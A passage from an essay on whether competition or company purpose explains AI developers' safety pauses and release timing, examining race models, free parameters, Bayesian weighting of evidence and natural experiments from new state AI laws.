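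Whether competition explains OpenAI's pause in August 2026 depends on which aspect of the pause we want to explain. The attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra best explain why the company paused rather than carried on. They also explain why it paused in August rather than in May, since it had the same competitors in both months. But competition is a very plausible explanation for why training stopped for two weeks rather than a year.

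This removes part of the dispute about Anthropic's six-week delay, because Amodei's defenders and critics want to explain different things. His defenders want to explain why Anthropic delayed at all, which purpose could do, and his critics want to explain why it didn't delay for much longer, which competition could do.

Competition among suppliers explains why the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI instead of accepting Anthropic's limits, but not why it labelled Anthropic a risk when it could have just switched suppliers.

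### Parameters that can fit anything

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, a measure of how much each team minds a rival's success. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2. If we observe safety of 0.4, an enmity of 0.5 fits, because 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If we observe safety of 0.8, an enmity of 0.25 fits equally well. Nobody has measured enmity at a real developer, so we can choose whichever value matches the safety we observe.

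Economists call such a number a free parameter. Enmity cannot be more than 1, so the formula still rules out safety below 0.2 with this lead. But any safety level from 0.2 to 1 would fit the formula.

We can test the formula by holding enmity fixed. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1, safety must fall from 0.4 to 0.2. If safety stayed at 0.4, the formula could hold only if enmity had halved at the same time, and we would need separate evidence of that, such as a new agreement between the developers to share profits.

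Company purpose can also be a free parameter, adjusted to fit whatever the company did. Saying that Anthropic's purpose was weak when it dropped its pledge in February 2026 and strong when it withheld Mythos that spring only redescribes the two decisions, unless there is separate evidence that the purpose changed.

Gan's figures have a less obvious version of the problem. Because Gan fits the strength of the contest to an assumed research share of 50 percent, the result cannot confirm that the contest caused the speed. The finding also depends very little on what the research share actually is, so data on that share give it little support. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the extra risk if Gan removes it first, and would account for 90 percent if the assumed share were 25 percent and 92 percent if it were 75 percent.

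Even a correct figure for speed would leave the cause unclear. The speed fixes only the product of two quantities, the prize's share of what developers stand to earn and the effect of a head start on the odds of winning it. Developers would go equally fast in these two markets:

| | Prize's share of earnings | Effect of a year's head start on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 50 percent | Multiplies them by 2.5 |
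| A smaller prize, a sharper contest | 25 percent | Multiplies them by 6 |

A real test would measure both quantities from sales and market shares, then compare the speed the model predicts with what developers do. For example, if a head start mattered as much as in the baseline but the prize were only 25 percent of earnings, the model would predict a research share of about 8 percent. This prediction would be a useful test because it could easily turn out to be wrong.

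### How much an observation should count

Friedman pointed out that if one theory fits the evidence, so do infinitely many others. When a tax raises the price of a product by exactly the amount of the tax, the market may be competitive, or it may be a monopoly whose customers respond in a particular way. He thought economists should then prefer the simpler and more fruitful theory. A race model is simpler than a history of seven founders and their beliefs, which is a good reason to try it first but not evidence that it is true.

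Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change our minds. Suppose we start by thinking that competition and purpose are equally likely to drive a developer's decisions, so the odds are 1 to 1. The developer then does something that had a probability of 0.6 if competition drives its decisions and 0.3 if purpose does. Multiplying the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.3 makes them 2 to 1 in favour of competition, or a probability of about 67 percent.

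If the event had a probability of 0.6 under both accounts, the odds stay at 1 to 1. The accounts are observationally equivalent here, so the event doesn't help us tell which is right, even though it may be dramatic and fit the theory perfectly. Many of the best-known decisions are probably close to this case. A developer that cares only about profit and one that cares about the world can both ask for a common rule and refuse to pause alone.

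We learn more from decisions that are much less likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose a developer pauses for a year while a rival overtakes it. If the probability of that was 0.05 under competition and 0.3 under purpose, seeing it happen would shift even odds to 6 to 1 in favour of purpose.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 were partly responses to the same accident, so counting them as two separate pieces of evidence would count that accident twice. We also can't calculate how strongly a case counts for or against a formula with a free parameter until we say which values of that parameter are likely. If we thought every enmity from 0 to 1 equally likely, then with a lead of 0.2 we should expect safety of 0.4 or less half the time and 0.8 or more a quarter of the time. Safety of 0.8 would then count mildly against the formula, but only if we had written down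 those expectations beforehand.

### What the models are good for

A model that does not explain any particular decision may still improve an argument. Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, discusses models that work out how concepts are related without reaching conclusions about the world. Tan's model of a race between two states can be read this way. It shows what would have to be true for the prospect of a worse catastrophe not to deter states from racing, whether or not any real race meets those conditions.

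A model can rank policies even when its numbers are guesses, as long as the ranking stays the same under other guesses. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe without a common rule is 66, 75 or 79 percent, depending on whether developers put 25, 50 or 75 percent of their computing power into research. With the rule, the risk is 6 percent in all three cases. The rule's advantage doesn't depend on the speed Gan had to assume, but it does depend on developers learning about safety over time. If they learned nothing, even a common rule would not slow them down.

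Qi's ranking of four policies shows both the value of such models and the risk of trusting them too early. In this model, an AI system gets better and safer the longer its developer works on it, and the first firm to release takes 70 percent of the market. Without rules, both firms release at time 0.38, although 2.64 would be best for society. A minimum quality standard delays release to 2.64. Voluntary commitments delay it to 2.40, but only because firms in the model can't break them. A tax equal to the harm delays it to 0.78.

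The fourth policy is a compulsory wait between announcing a finished system and releasing it, during which the developer may not change the system. Qi concludes that this is worse than no rule, because firms would announce earlier by the length of the wait and release a worse product on the same day as before. The proof doesn't support this. The wait reduces every payoff by the same percentage, whatever date a firm chooses, so it doesn't change which date is best. Both firms should announce at 0.38, as they would with no rule, and release the same system a little later. On the paper's own measure of welfare, a wait of 0.19 should score about −0.58, slightly better than the −0.59 for no rule. Qi reports −1.14 for that wait.

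Someone who relied on the published ranking might have opposed the government's 30-day review of new models for the wrong reason. But readers can find the mistake because the paper states its payoffs exactly, whereas a warning in a newspaper column that firms would "rush to announce" would have been much harder to check.

### Studies that could separate the accounts

To learn whether competition causes a safety decision, researchers need cases in which competitive pressure changes while purpose, beliefs and danger stay roughly the same, or the other way round.

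| What to compare | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The same developer under different laws, such as those of the EU and the US | What a law changes when owners, managers and purpose are the same | A developer may use one set of safeguards everywhere |
| Different developers in one market | Whether purpose, beliefs or customers matter when rivals are the same | No two developers are in the same position |
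| Release dates after a rival's launch | Whether a rival's move shortens testing | New chips or techniques may reach everyone at once |
| A developer's conduct as leader and as follower | Whether losing a lead makes it less careful | Its newer models may also be more dangerous |
| Developers before and after a rule takes effect | Whether a rule that also binds rivals makes a developer more careful | Other things change at the same time |

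Qi notes that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models between 12 and 24 November 2025, and treats this as an early sign that firms release together once one of them is about to release. To judge this, we need to know how often releases would coincide by chance. A developer that released six models a year at random times would release at least one in about a fifth of all two-week periods. If it did so in half of the two-week periods that followed a rival's launch, its timing would probably not be random. Researchers would still have to show that it had cut its testing short, because a developer can also respond to a rival by releasing a model that was already ready.

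Qi leaves a proper statistical test of these predictions to later work. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han cannot replace that test because it did not vary competition.

New laws will soon provide natural experiments. New York's frontier AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and SB 315 in Illinois requires audits from 2028. Researchers could compare developers that a law covers with similar ones that it doesn't. Suppose the average time spent testing a new model rises from 30 days to 40 among covered developers after the law takes effect, and from 20 to 26 among the others. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, it added 4 days, which is the 10-day increase minus the 6-day increase.

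Developers' compliance with a safety law would be evidence about the law rather than about competition, since a monopolist would obey it too. To study competition, researchers should check whether the law also covers each developer's closest rivals. If developers cut corners because they fear being overtaken, the law should improve safety more at a developer whose main rivals must also obey it than at one whose main rivals are exempt. If developers don't care about the danger, it should make little difference who else is covered.

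The date of the New York law falls between the White House accord's two deadlines, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. If Anthropic or OpenAI tests its models for longer next spring, either the law or the accord could be responsible. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to study developers that the law covers but that did not sign the accord. The Illinois audits start a year later, so researchers have a better chance of distinguishing their effect from that of the New York law, unless Congress overrides both state laws before then.

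There are also very few frontier developers. If a researcher predicted whether each of five developers would test for longer or shorter, and the changes were independent, the researcher would get all five right by luck only one time in 32. But developers that face the same law, the same new chips and the same accidents will tend to change together, so five correct predictions might be little more evidence than one. Publishing the predictions before the law takes effect would help, as would stating what each developer would have to do to prove them wrong.
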